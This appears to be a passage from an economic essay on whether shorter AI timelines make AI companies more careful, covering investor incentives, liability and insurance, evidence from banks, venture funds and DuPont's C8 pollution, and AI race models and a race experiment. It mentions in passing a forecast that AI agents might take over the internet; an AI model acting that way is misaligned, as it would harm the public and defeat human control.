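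Delay does harm in these models because people die while they wait. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people die each year. If the risk of catastrophe is already fairly low, another year of testing is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points. A healthy 45-year-old's chance of dying in the next year is only a few tenths of a per cent, so a much smaller reduction in risk would make the wait worthwhile for her. Bostrom accepts that healthy, comfortable people should prefer a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor. Most heads of AI companies are healthy and all are comfortable, so by his argument they have less reason to hurry than most people.

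Some people with less time left disagree that they should want to hurry. The statistician Olle Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom as arguing for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

The hope of a longer life is a reason to avoid delay, but not to spend less on safety. Someone who expects to live another 1,400 years if all goes well has far more to lose than someone who expects another 40, so she should be more willing to pay for monitoring, security and any research that doesn't postpone the launch. Hopes of a cure for ageing therefore do little to justify an AI company's leaders neglecting these measures.

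*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, because a company that halved the risk of its system might be willing to release it sooner.

### Why extinction doesn't affect which shares to buy

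An investor who fears a disaster would normally avoid the company most likely to cause it, which would make it harder for that company to raise money. This deterrent fails when the disaster is extinction. Suppose shares in a careful company will be worth $100 if nothing goes wrong, and shares in a careless one $110 because it spends less on safety. The careless company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which might bankrupt it or kill everyone.

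| Value of a share | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | $100 | $110 |
| The careless company goes bankrupt | $100 | $0 |
| Everyone dies | $0 | $0 |
| Average, with a 10% chance of bankruptcy | $100 | $99 |
| Average, with a 10% chance of extinction | $90 | $99 |

The careful company is the better investment if the danger is bankruptcy, but the careless one is better if the danger is extinction, because extinction would destroy the careful company's shares too. Raising the chance of extinction to 50% would cut the average payoff to $50 for the careful company and $55 for the careless one, and the careless company would stay ahead at any chance below 100%. Since no other investment would survive extinction either, the investor does best financially by choosing whatever pays most if everyone survives.

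She might still refuse to fund the careless company because she wants to live. But if she owns a tiny fraction of the shares, her decision will hardly affect what the company does, and someone else will take the $110. A shareholder with enough votes to change the company's policy faces the same choice as the founder discussed earlier, between her own money and everyone's lives.

Large pension and index funds have a better financial reason to care about disasters that people would survive. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would lose $20 billion if a $2 trillion AI company collapsed. If the disaster also cut the value of other listed companies by $30 trillion, the fund would lose another $300 billion. So it should want the AI company to spend much more on safety than the company's other shareholders would want. But it may have little influence where founders control most of the ordinary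 votes, as they do at Anthropic.

### Liability, insurance and regulation

If companies neglect harm mainly because other people bear it, the natural remedy is to make the companies pay for it. Roe wants a carbon tax for the climate. For pollution that companies hide, he suggests rewarding whistleblowers and awarding damages larger than the harm, to make up for the times polluters go unpunished. In ECGI's *Does stock market short-termism make capitalism irresponsible?*, he suggests that politicians prefer to attack short-termism because complaining about the stock market is popular, unlike taxing petrol.

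Liability works well for accidents that an AI company can afford, but the judgment-proof problem limits it for larger ones. The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the $50 billion safety programme from the earlier example, a company that adopted it would avoid liability under negligence, but would only halve its chance of having to pay under strict liability. Avoiding liability would be worth up to 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which is twice the benefit under strict liability but still less than the programme's cost.

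The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for disasters that nearly happened. If an AI system did $50 million of damage, and the same failure had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion, a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages. The company would pay while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate odds that experts disagree about, and the proposal deters nothing if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe.

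Boards could also give executives pay that loses value when the company fails, like the bankers' pensions. This would make executives more careful about bankruptcy, but only slightly more careful about extinction than owning shares already makes them.

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's point that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to insure. An insurer that had to cover the damage would charge careless developers more and inspect their work. Insurers may be starting to do this for ordinary accidents. National Law Review compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first covered unintentionally, then excluded, and finally sold separate policies for. But by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in the general liability policies they sell to American businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About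 AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some of the new AI policies exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which would rule out most of what the leading companies sell.

Compulsory insurance for the worst disasters faces the limit that Anthropic described to its investors. If a government required $100 trillion of cover, no company could buy it, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Companies would still bear hardly any of the worst losses if the government required only as much cover as insurers can provide. Bloomberg Law's article, which advises business customers on their policies, acknowledges that insurance may be largely irrelevant to civilisation-scale harm.

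That leaves regulation, which can require a company to take precautions before anything goes wrong and doesn't depend on what it could pay afterwards. Shavell made this case in a 1984 article comparing regulation with liability. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips AI companies use to train their models, to pay for safety research. This would spread the cost roughly as his model assumes. But regulators have to know which precautions work, and the companies usually know more than they do. One country's rules also don't stop a disaster that starts in another.

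A short timeline may make it easier to win political support for AI safety. Roe points out that governments answer to today's public and that nobody represents future generations, so voters have little direct reason to demand protection against a harm a century away. If the harm is three years away, nearly all of its adult victims can vote now.

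## What other industries did when ruin was near or far

Economists can test the horizon mismatch argument outside AI. It predicts that people who will soon sell their shares will invest less in anything that pays off late, and that people who could lose their fortunes while still in their jobs will be careful. Studies of share vesting and venture funds support the prediction about investment, though the vesting effect is modest. American banks before 2008 are evidence against the prediction about caution, because their chief executives kept fortunes in their own banks' shares and still took risks that endangered them.

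### Chief executives with shares about to vest

A chief executive who expects bad years may both sell her shares and cut investment, so a link between sales and cuts wouldn't show that one caused the other. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, avoid this problem by counting the shares and options due to vest each quarter. Boards usually set vesting dates several years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how the company is doing now, but they predict when chief executives sell.

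The sample has 26,724 observations from 2006 to 2010, each covering one American company's chief executive in one quarter. When the value of vesting shares and options rose by one standard deviation, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, and growth in research and capital spending slowed. Over a year, the shortfall came to 0.2% of the company's total assets, which is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million at the median company.

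Companies also gave more upbeat guidance about their earnings in those quarters, and chief executives did much of their selling soon afterwards. Share prices rose by an average of 2.5% around these announcements. The average chief executive sold $960,000 of shares within 20 trading days, so the gain was about $24,000, which seems a small reward for holding back a company's research.

Edmans and colleagues doubt two explanations that would make the cuts harmless. The first is that chief executives usually invest too much, and worrying about the share price makes them drop wasteful projects. If they were making the whole company more efficient, one might expect other costs to fall and sales to grow faster, but neither happened. The second is that boards timed the vesting dates for quarters when they expected few good opportunities. But the result held when the researchers counted only grants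 at least two years old, which boards would have found harder to time. Some of the lost investment growth also came back over the next three quarters, which suggests that chief executives postponed worthwhile projects.

None of this measures the long-run damage directly. In a later paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) acknowledges that such damage is difficult to show and looks for it in share buybacks and takeovers. Companies did more of both when their chief executives had more shares about to vest, and their share returns in the years after these deals were worse when more shares were vesting. Flammer and Bansal, whom the 2016 study cites, found that shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to longer-term results improved long-run performance.

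Shorter AI timelines do little to reduce this kind of quarterly pressure, but they make giving in to it more dangerous. In the earlier model, the chance of the harm arriving in any given quarter is about 0.6% with a 30-year median and 5.6% with a 3-year median. Delaying a safety project by three months is therefore almost ten times as risky on the shorter timeline, even if executives do it no more often.

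### Venture funds near the end of their lives

Venture funds provide a more direct test of horizons because their contracts set an end date. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) compares funds of different ages, and each fund's early investments with its later ones. The second comparison helps rule out the explanation that some managers like young companies more than others do.

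Venture funds with more time left chose younger companies at an earlier stage of development. Those companies later increased their stock of patents significantly more than companies backed by funds with less time. The pattern was stronger among experienced venture firms. According to the published version of the study, these firms spread their investments over more funds of different ages, so they may be better able to match a slow project with a fund that has enough time left.

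This is good evidence that investors consider their own deadlines when they choose companies. It is weaker evidence that a deadline changes how a company behaves after the investment, because companies that appeal to a fund in its second year differ in many ways from those that appeal to it in its eighth. Patents are also a poor measure of safety work, since a company can do much of it without patenting anything.

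Barrot found that the time a fund had left mattered less in hot markets, perhaps because investors could sell young companies sooner. Few markets have been hotter than AI in 2026, so fund deadlines may matter less to AI companies than to most start-ups.

### Whether the effects add up

Roe, who blames externalities for most of the damage that people attribute to short-termism, reviews the empirical research in *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022) and finds no consensus on whether the stock market makes companies too short-sighted. He also argues that most studies could not settle the question for the whole economy, because they usually test whether a particular pressure, such as short-vesting options or an activist hedge fund, makes the affected companies more short-sighted. Even if it does, the economy as a whole could still have enough investment.

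Suppose a fund with two years left turns down a company whose drug will take eight years to develop. If a new fund backs the company instead, the drug still reaches patients and the economy loses nothing. Such replacement isn't perfect even within venture capital. Barrot found that a larger share of venture capital went to mature companies when the average fund had less time left. But established companies, universities and governments also pay for research, and can fill some of the gap.

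If one AI company stops studying how models work inside, a rival or a university may continue the research. But nobody else can guard that company's servers, monitor the agents it runs internally or hold back its next release. Roe's doubts about economy-wide damage are therefore less reassuring for AI, where one company's neglect could cause a disaster even if the industry as a whole invested heavily in safety.

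### Bank executives with fortunes at stake

At the end of 2006, American bank executives faced a near-term danger and had a great deal of money at risk. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 98 large banks and other lenders, 95 of which had full data on their chief executives' pay and shareholdings. The median chief executive held $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options, over eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million, and both firms collapsed within two years.

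Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did worse in the financial crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if a large stake made people careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's shares rose by 1%, and compared this with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. After adjusting for the bank's size, its recent returns and several other characteristics, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and option grants, which many people blamed for the crisis, did not predict worse results after the same adjustments.

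The chief executives mostly kept their shares as the crisis developed. More than three-quarters reported no sales, and a search of regulatory filings found no sign that any had hedged against a fall. On average they lost $31.5 million, about half of what their shares had been worth, though the median loss was only $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives took risks they believed would benefit shareholders and themselves, and did not expect the losses.

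The link between stakes and returns is a correlation, and it depends on how one measures the stake. The chief executive's percentage ownership of the bank did not significantly predict the bank's returns. Nearly all the chief executives also had a lot to lose, so the comparison is between large stakes and very large ones and can't show how people with nothing at risk would have behaved.

Shareholders can also gain from gambles that hurt everyone else, as in Roe's example of the bankers, so protecting shareholders is an easier standard than protecting the public. The bank study tests whether personal stakes protected shareholders and finds no sign that they did.

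### What Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had already taken out

The top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman lost enormous amounts in 2008 but still came out well ahead over the period from 2000. Many commentators had assumed that the crash wiped them out along with everyone else. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the executives had taken out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman in cash bonuses and share sales since 2000. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period. In a Financial Times article, *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, the same three wrote that the firms had left the executives "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership.

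*Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) examines whether the firms' heavy borrowing and risk-taking came from hubris and bad judgement or from flawed incentives. Hubris would be the more natural explanation if the executives had lost everything, but they profited overall, so incentives remain a possible explanation.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz knew of these payouts but thought they had little bearing on their question, which was what the executives still stood to lose at the end of 2006. They have a point, because money that Fuld took out in 2003 was safe whatever he decided later. But the payouts rewarded him each year for the strategy that eventually failed, and someone with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank may worry less about losing the rest.

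The disagreement is partly about what we can infer from the executives keeping their shares. Suppose a risky strategy pays an executive an extra $20 million in cash each year, but creates a 5% yearly chance of a collapse that would destroy $200 million of his shares. He would lose an average of $10 million a year from that risk, so he still comes out ahead. If he doesn't know which year the collapse will come, he may well be holding his shares when it does. We could then infer from his losses that he didn't know the date, but not that he was unaware of the danger.

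An executive who took that danger seriously would probably still have sold some of his shares to spread his risk. Company rules typically require chief executives to hold shares worth three to five times their salary, and the median bank chief executive held more than 25 times his. Most could have sold many of their shares and chose not to, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz's reading seems right for the typical bank. Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two firms, both of which had failed. Their figures show that the executives could afford to gamble, but not that they knew they were gambling.

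On either reading, the executives were not careful enough even though the danger was within their horizon. They may not have seen it, or they may have already taken out enough money to survive it comfortably.

### DuPont and the chemical C8

DuPont's executives knew much more about the danger they were creating, but the company did not pay heavily for it until decades later. From 1951 to 2013, the American chemical company released C8, also called PFOA, from a plant in West Virginia where it used the chemical to make Teflon. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct one of DuPont's decisions from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits.

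By 1984, DuPont's scientists knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year the company found it in local drinking water. Executives met in May to choose between giving up the chemical, burning the waste and carrying on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured giving it up, but the executives chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

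Giving up C8 might have cost DuPont a business worth about $1.1 billion, while burning the waste would have cost $18.8 million, including running costs in later years. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby. (All figures are 1984 values.) Burning the waste was clearly the best choice for society, because it would have cost about a twentieth of the value of the harm it could have reduced.

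Burning the waste may not have been the best choice for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, but nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the return on short-term government debt at the time, and find that they were worth only about $100 million. The $670 million that DuPont paid in 2017 was worth about $31 million. Without counting damage to the company's reputation, burning the waste would have paid for itself only if the executives saw at least a 19% chance of getting caught.

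Shapira and Zingales think the executives put the chance below that. Companies rarely reported dangerous chemicals, and regulators rarely found them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered an amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports of chemical risks, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. DuPont got caught after a farmer whose cattle had died found a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew where to look in their files.

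Delay made a large difference to the calculation. If DuPont had faced the same penalties after three years, adjusted for the 4.2% inflation expected in 1984, the penalties would have been worth roughly $315 million at the time of the meeting. Burning the waste would then have paid for itself if the chance of getting caught was above about 6%. A nearer penalty might have changed the decision, but only if the executives thought they were at least that likely to be caught.

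The calculation is for a shareholder who would have held their shares until 2017 and counted every penalty, discounted at an ordinary market rate, so it doesn't depend on anyone having a short horizon. The executives had even less to fear, because by the time the news came out, those involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

The harm also fell almost entirely on other people. If the chance of getting caught was 10%, DuPont could expect to pay about $10 million, less than 3% of the cost of the harm it was doing. The company was much more careful with its own staff. After learning that C8 caused birth defects in rats, it monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical. Two of the babies had defects of the eyes or nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but did not warn the public.

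This is one case, and nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, but it left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its reputation for planning ahead and treating people well made it one of the companies they least expected to behave this way.

### What carries over to AI

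Most bank executives did not forecast the crash, but some AI leaders have published forecasts of danger. Amodei, for example, warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and gave dates. If the bankers failed because they did not see the danger coming, he should be more careful than they were when facing a similar danger. The banks' failure is therefore weak evidence that AI companies will ignore harms their own leaders predict.

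It is a better reason to worry about investors and executives who don't share those forecasts, because they are in much the same position as bankers were in 2006.

If the bankers failed because they had already taken out so much money, knowing about the danger helps less. AI staff who can sell a large part of their shares within months of a listing may soon have enough to live on whatever happens to the company. They would still lose money if a disaster destroyed the company, but many could afford the loss.

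A person can also forecast a danger from AI without expecting their own company to cause it. A banker in 2006 could have thought that house prices were too high and still trusted his own bank's loans. The head of an AI company may likewise expect the industry to have a serious accident, but at a less careful rival. That forecast would give him a reason to support regulation, but a weaker reason to spend more on his own company's safety.

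DuPont's executives had evidence about their own product, but it didn't make them careful about the people living near the plant. Shapira and Zingales argue that the threat to a company's reputation deters it from causing harm when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when the harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. An attack by AI agents that shut down hospitals next year would be easy to notice and probably easy to trace. If persuasive AI gradually made people worse at working out what is true, the harm would be more like C8 in the water supply, because nobody could easily show who was responsible.

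DuPont also chose not to pay for further research into C8's effects, because bad results could have threatened a profitable product. An AI company might have a similar reason to avoid a test for dangerous capabilities if a bad result would force it to delay a release. A shorter timeline makes the test more useful to society, but the company would still have the same reason to avoid it.

Some bankers may have seen the danger but felt unable to avoid it. Fahlenbrach and Stulz mention that chief executives may have expanded their subprime mortgage business because they feared that investors would punish them, and that they would lose their jobs, if they did not. A chief executive in that position could expect a crash within two years and still take the risk, because he might lose his job within one if he refused.

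## Whether competition makes the horizon irrelevant

The horizon mismatch argument compares a future harm with a present cost, but leaves out what the company hopes to gain. An AI system capable of great harm could also make its developer the most valuable company in history, at about the same time as the harm occurs. If a forecast moves from 2056 to 2029, both the possible harm and the possible gain are 27 years closer.

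In the earlier model, moving the median date from 30 years away to three made a firm with a five-year horizon weigh the harm 6.5 times as heavily. The same formula applies to any gain that arrives with the technology, so the firm also weighs the prize 6.5 times as heavily, and the balance between the two stays the same.

How much this matters depends on whether the company improves safety by spending money or by delaying its system. Suppose either approach would save its owners an expected $10 billion in future losses. The company could spend $3 billion on monitoring now, or it could delay its system by six months, which would cut its chance of winning a $500 billion prize by four percentage points.

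| Value to the firm today | Before discounting | 30-year median | 3-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $10 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Cost of monitoring | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Cost of delay (a smaller chance of the prize) | $20 billion | $1.7 billion | $11.3 billion |

Monitoring is worth paying for only when the date is near. Delay costs the company twice what it saves, whether the date is near or distant. A shorter timeline should therefore make a company more willing to spend money on safety, but no more willing to slow down.

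The balance can shift if the prize and the harm arrive at different times. If the harm comes three years after the prize, the firm weighs a dollar of harm at about 35% of a dollar of prize when the median is 30 years away, and at about 44% when the median is three years away. The lag favours racing in both cases, but slightly less when the median is nearer.

Shareholders can also profit from AGI before any company builds it. If buyers start to expect AGI in 2029 and bid a company's shares up from $100 to $160, an engineer who sells hers next spring makes $60 a share, whether the company later wins, loses or causes a disaster. The price would also reflect the risk of disaster if buyers feared it enough, but shares tend to go to the investors who worry least. An earlier expected date can therefore give people who can sell soon more reason to hurry without making them more careful.

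### A race model without dates

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and build on it.

Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a rival's winning without one is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At *e* = 1, a team considers the two equally bad.

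Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of the prize. If it stays behind, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.2. It therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The leader can't afford to be that careful, so it settles for 0.4. In general:

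winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Close races are the most dangerous. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can take more risk when they know more about their position in the race.

The model doesn't specify when anything happens. The leader runs a 60% risk of disaster even though it would suffer the disaster itself, and it would run the same risk if the disaster were certain to come within its executives' tenure. Discounting every outcome by the same factor doesn't change any of the choices. A horizon could matter only by changing enmity. A leader who thought disaster ten times as bad as losing, and knew that the follower agreed, would have an enmity of 0.1. With a lead of 0.2, it could then be completely safe.

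### Short races and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, added time to the race. Two firms compete over a number of rounds, and in each round a firm is either careful or rushes. The model has these parts:

- *W* is the number of rounds that a careful firm needs to finish.
- *B* is the prize for finishing first, which the firms split if they tie.
- *b* is the income from selling products in each round. The firms share it in proportion to their speed.
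- *c* is what a careful firm spends on safety in each round.
- *s* is the speed of a firm that rushes, when a careful firm's speed is 1.
- *p_r* is the probability that a firm that always rushes has a setback and loses everything it has gained.

A further setting gives the chance that someone catches a firm rushing, in which case it loses that round's income.

In the main example, *B* is 10,000, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5. Two careful firms each earn 1 per round, which is their half-share of *b* (2) minus the cost of safety (1). Two firms that rush earn 2 each. If only one rushes, it earns 2.4 and the careful firm earns 0.6.

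In a short race, with *W* = 100, these amounts hardly matter next to the prize. A lone winner that took 100 rounds would average 100 a round from the prize, and one that rushed would average 150, because it would finish in two-thirds of the time. With a setback probability of 0.6 and no chance of getting caught, the average payoffs per round are:

| This firm's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
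|---|---|---|
| Careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Rushes | 61 | 31 |

Both firms would be better off if both were careful (51 each) than if both rushed (31 each), but each does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. When *p_r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33, two firms that rush do better than two careful firms, because they share the prize sooner and setbacks are unlikely. Above that threshold, two careful firms do better, but careful conduct prevails only when *p_r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Han and colleagues work out which conduct prevails by imagining a population of firms that copy whichever competitors are doing best. Careful conduct tends to spread if it earns more than rushing does against an even mix of careful and rushing rivals.

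The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. Above 0.78, in the "compliance zone", setbacks are so likely that firms are careful without regulation. Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", firms rush, and the pair gains from it. The "dilemma zone" lies between the two thresholds. Firms there rush although they would do better if all were careful, so rules that made them careful would help.

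In a long race, with *W* = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so the firms care almost entirely about selling products. The table shows how high *p_r* must be in each kind of race if nobody catches firms that rush. It includes firms that start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

| | Short race (*W* = 100) | Long race (*W* = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
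| Careful conduct is better for the pair | above 0.33 | above 0.50 |
| Firms that are always careful prevail over firms that rush | above 0.78 | above 0.64 |
| Firms that copy their rival prevail over firms that rush | above 0.78 | above 0.25 |

The largest difference is in the last row. In a long race, a firm that copies its rival can punish rushing for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so rushing gains little. In a short race, a rival that rushes in the first round gets half a step ahead, and the copying firm then rushes too but never catches up and loses the prize. Retaliation deters rushing so strongly in the long race that, when *p_r* is between 0.25 and 0.50, firms are careful even though both would earn more by rushing.

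In Han's model, a shorter timeline can make firms less careful, whereas the horizon mismatch argument implies it should make them more careful. When the probability of a setback is 0.6, firms that copy their rivals keep a long race safe, but all firms rush in a short one.

A million rounds is an extreme case, and a round isn't a year. Whether an industry resembles the long race or the short one depends on whether the prize, spread over the time left, is worth much more than ordinary sales. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and the industry sells $50 billion of AI a year. Spread over 30 years, the prize is worth about $33 billion a year, which is less than sales. Spread over three years, it is worth about $333 billion, nearly seven times sales. A fall in the median date from 30 years to three could therefore move an industry from something like the long race towards the short one.

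The model doesn't directly test the horizon argument, because none of its firms has shareholders who sell early. It does show that shorter timelines can weaken a different restraint on firms, the fear of what a rival will do later.

### More rivals and shared disasters

Adding teams makes a short race more dangerous. With five teams, careful conduct prevails only when *p_r* is above 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one team will rush and take the prize. Careful conduct still becomes collectively better at 0.33, so the dilemma zone between these two values covers most of the range.

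The results also depend on which firms compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the firms in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. When all the firms had the same number of rivals, the results hardly changed. When a few firms had many rivals and most had few, rushing became much less common in both short and long races. This uneven network might describe the wider AI industry, with its thousands of small firms. The handful of companies building the most capable systems all compete with one another, so the original result probably fits them better.

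So far, a setback has hurt only the firm that rushed. Han and colleagues found that if a disaster also hits careful rivals, the thresholds in a short race stay the same, even when a careful rival loses everything it has earned. A careful firm that loses the race to a rushing one makes only 0.6 a round, while the winner makes about 150, so losing the 0.6 as well hardly affects anyone's choice.

In a long race, firms rush more when one firm's disaster also harms its rival. Being careful no longer protects a firm from its rival's accidents, so the firm has less reason to be careful. When a disaster takes everything from both firms, the level of risk at which copying firms prevail rises from 0.25 to 0.50.

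These results depend on how the model defines a disaster. In the model, a firm can lose only what it has gained in the race. A real disaster could also destroy wealth the firm's owners had before the race, and human extinction would kill them.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a race towards a shared disaster need not be a prisoner's dilemma. If rushing makes it more likely that everyone will die, including the people who rush, they may do better to hold back even if a rival doesn't.

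A game with two firms and made-up numbers shows when she is right. The prize is worth 10. If only one firm rushes, it takes the whole prize, and otherwise the firms split it. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both are careful, 10% if one rushes and 15% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each firm also loses *L*. When *L* is 10, a firm that rushes alone has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 10, so its expected payoff is 8.

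| This firm's expected payoff | *L* = 10 | *L* = 60 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It rushes and its rival is careful | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| It is careful and its rival rushes | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| Both rush | 2.75 | −4.75 | −10.75 |

When *L* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing yields 8 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 2.75 instead of −1 against one that rushes. When *L* is 60, each firm should do whatever it expects the other to do. When *L* is 100, being careful is best whatever the rival does. The first case changes to the second at *L* = 40, and the second to the third at *L* = 85.

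Grace's objection is therefore correct for large losses, but even a loss six times as big as the prize doesn't guarantee that firms will be careful. At *L* = 60, a firm should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival will be too. At *L* = 45, that threshold rises to 80%. Firms in this position need to trust each other, or be able to check each other's conduct, more than they need to be patient.

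The choice also depends heavily on how much danger a second rushing firm adds. If its rival is already rushing, a firm that holds back reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 10%. If the chance were 10% whether one or both firms rushed, no loss would be large enough to make a firm hold back when its rival rushed. If the risks were independent, the chance would be 19% when both rushed, and any loss above 45 would be enough. People who disagree about whether unilateral restraint makes sense may be disagreeing about how much risk the second firm adds.

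### How large the loss is for people at AI companies

The size of *L* depends on how much of the loss falls on the people deciding, which varies greatly even within one company. Suppose winning the race alone would double the value of the company's shares. A shareholder who considered only her money would lose at most what her shares are worth now, so *L* would be 10 and she would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *L* would exceed 40 only if the prize added less than a quarter to the value of her shares, and investors in AI companies are hoping for more than that.

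An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose both the shares and her life in an extinction. If she values her life at $10 million, her total loss would be $12 million, six times the $2 million she could gain, so *L* is 60. She would want her company to be careful as long as she thought its rival might be careful too. A founder with $20 billion in shares who valued her life the same would have an *L* of barely more than 10. Rushing against a careful rival would benefit her unless she valued her life at $60 billion or more. Many founders may value their lives that highly, since a second $20 billion would add little to their lives.

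A closer date does not make *L* larger. For the shareholder, the prize and the loss gain weight in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. For people who fear for their own lives, the loss shrinks relative to the prize. The prize moves inside their financial horizon, which raises its weight 6.5-fold in the earlier model. The danger was already within their lifetimes, so its weight rises less, only doubling for someone who expects to live another 45 years and discounts at 2%. Such a person may still fear the disaster more than they want the prize, but the closer date shifts the balance towards racing.

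### People playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants recruited online played a version of Han's race for money. Each participant played a company in a technology race. In each round, they chose between a safe option that moved them one step forward and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 steps. The payments per round were the same as in Han's model. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

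Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner then faced a possible setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The paper's calculations give the same three kinds of game as the two-firm example. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome would be for both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and for both to be safe when it is above 92%. Between those values, either outcome would be stable.

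| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings each if both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Expected earnings each if both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| How often participants chose the unsafe option | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The choices come from 338 participants and exclude the first round. In the 90% group, a pair that always chose the unsafe option could expect to earn about an eighth as much as a safe pair, yet participants chose it more than half the time. The prospect of losing their own earnings seems to have restrained them very little.

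Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They later added a 10% group, which rushed more often, but the three groups played at different times and came from different places. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their behavior in the race either.

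The best predictor of a participant's choice was what the rival had just done. After a rival chose the unsafe option, the odds that a participant would do so in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. This fits the idea that people rush because they fear falling behind, but this analysis was not planned in advance. In the planned model, the corresponding effect fell just short of statistical significance.

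The evidence about falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen the safe option, people who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this result is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. When a participant had just chosen the unsafe option and the rival the safe one, the estimated relationship is reversed. The study also cautions that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

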